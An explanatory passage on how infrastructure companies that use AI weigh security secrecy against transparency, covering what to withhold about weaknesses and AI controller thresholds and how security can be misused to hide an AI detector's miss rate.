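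Security limits what a company can publish. In its January 2026 blog post on cyber regulation, Ofgem warned that some state-linked groups now target the industrial control systems that infrastructure relies on. It also described attackers who enter a system in advance and wait, so information a company publishes could still be useful to them long afterwards.

A company should keep secret any weakness it has not yet fixed, the exact sensor readings that make an AI controller disconnect equipment, and the locations of damaged parts whose failure could cut off a town's energy supply. Even within the company, only the people fixing a weakness need instructions for exploiting it. The board needs to know how much damage the weakness could do and when it will be fixed.

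However, companies can also use security as an excuse to hide poor performance. The network company could publish that its AI misses one in five photographs of defects without revealing where any of the defects are. If the project manager wants to keep that number secret, someone outside the project should ask how an attacker could use it.
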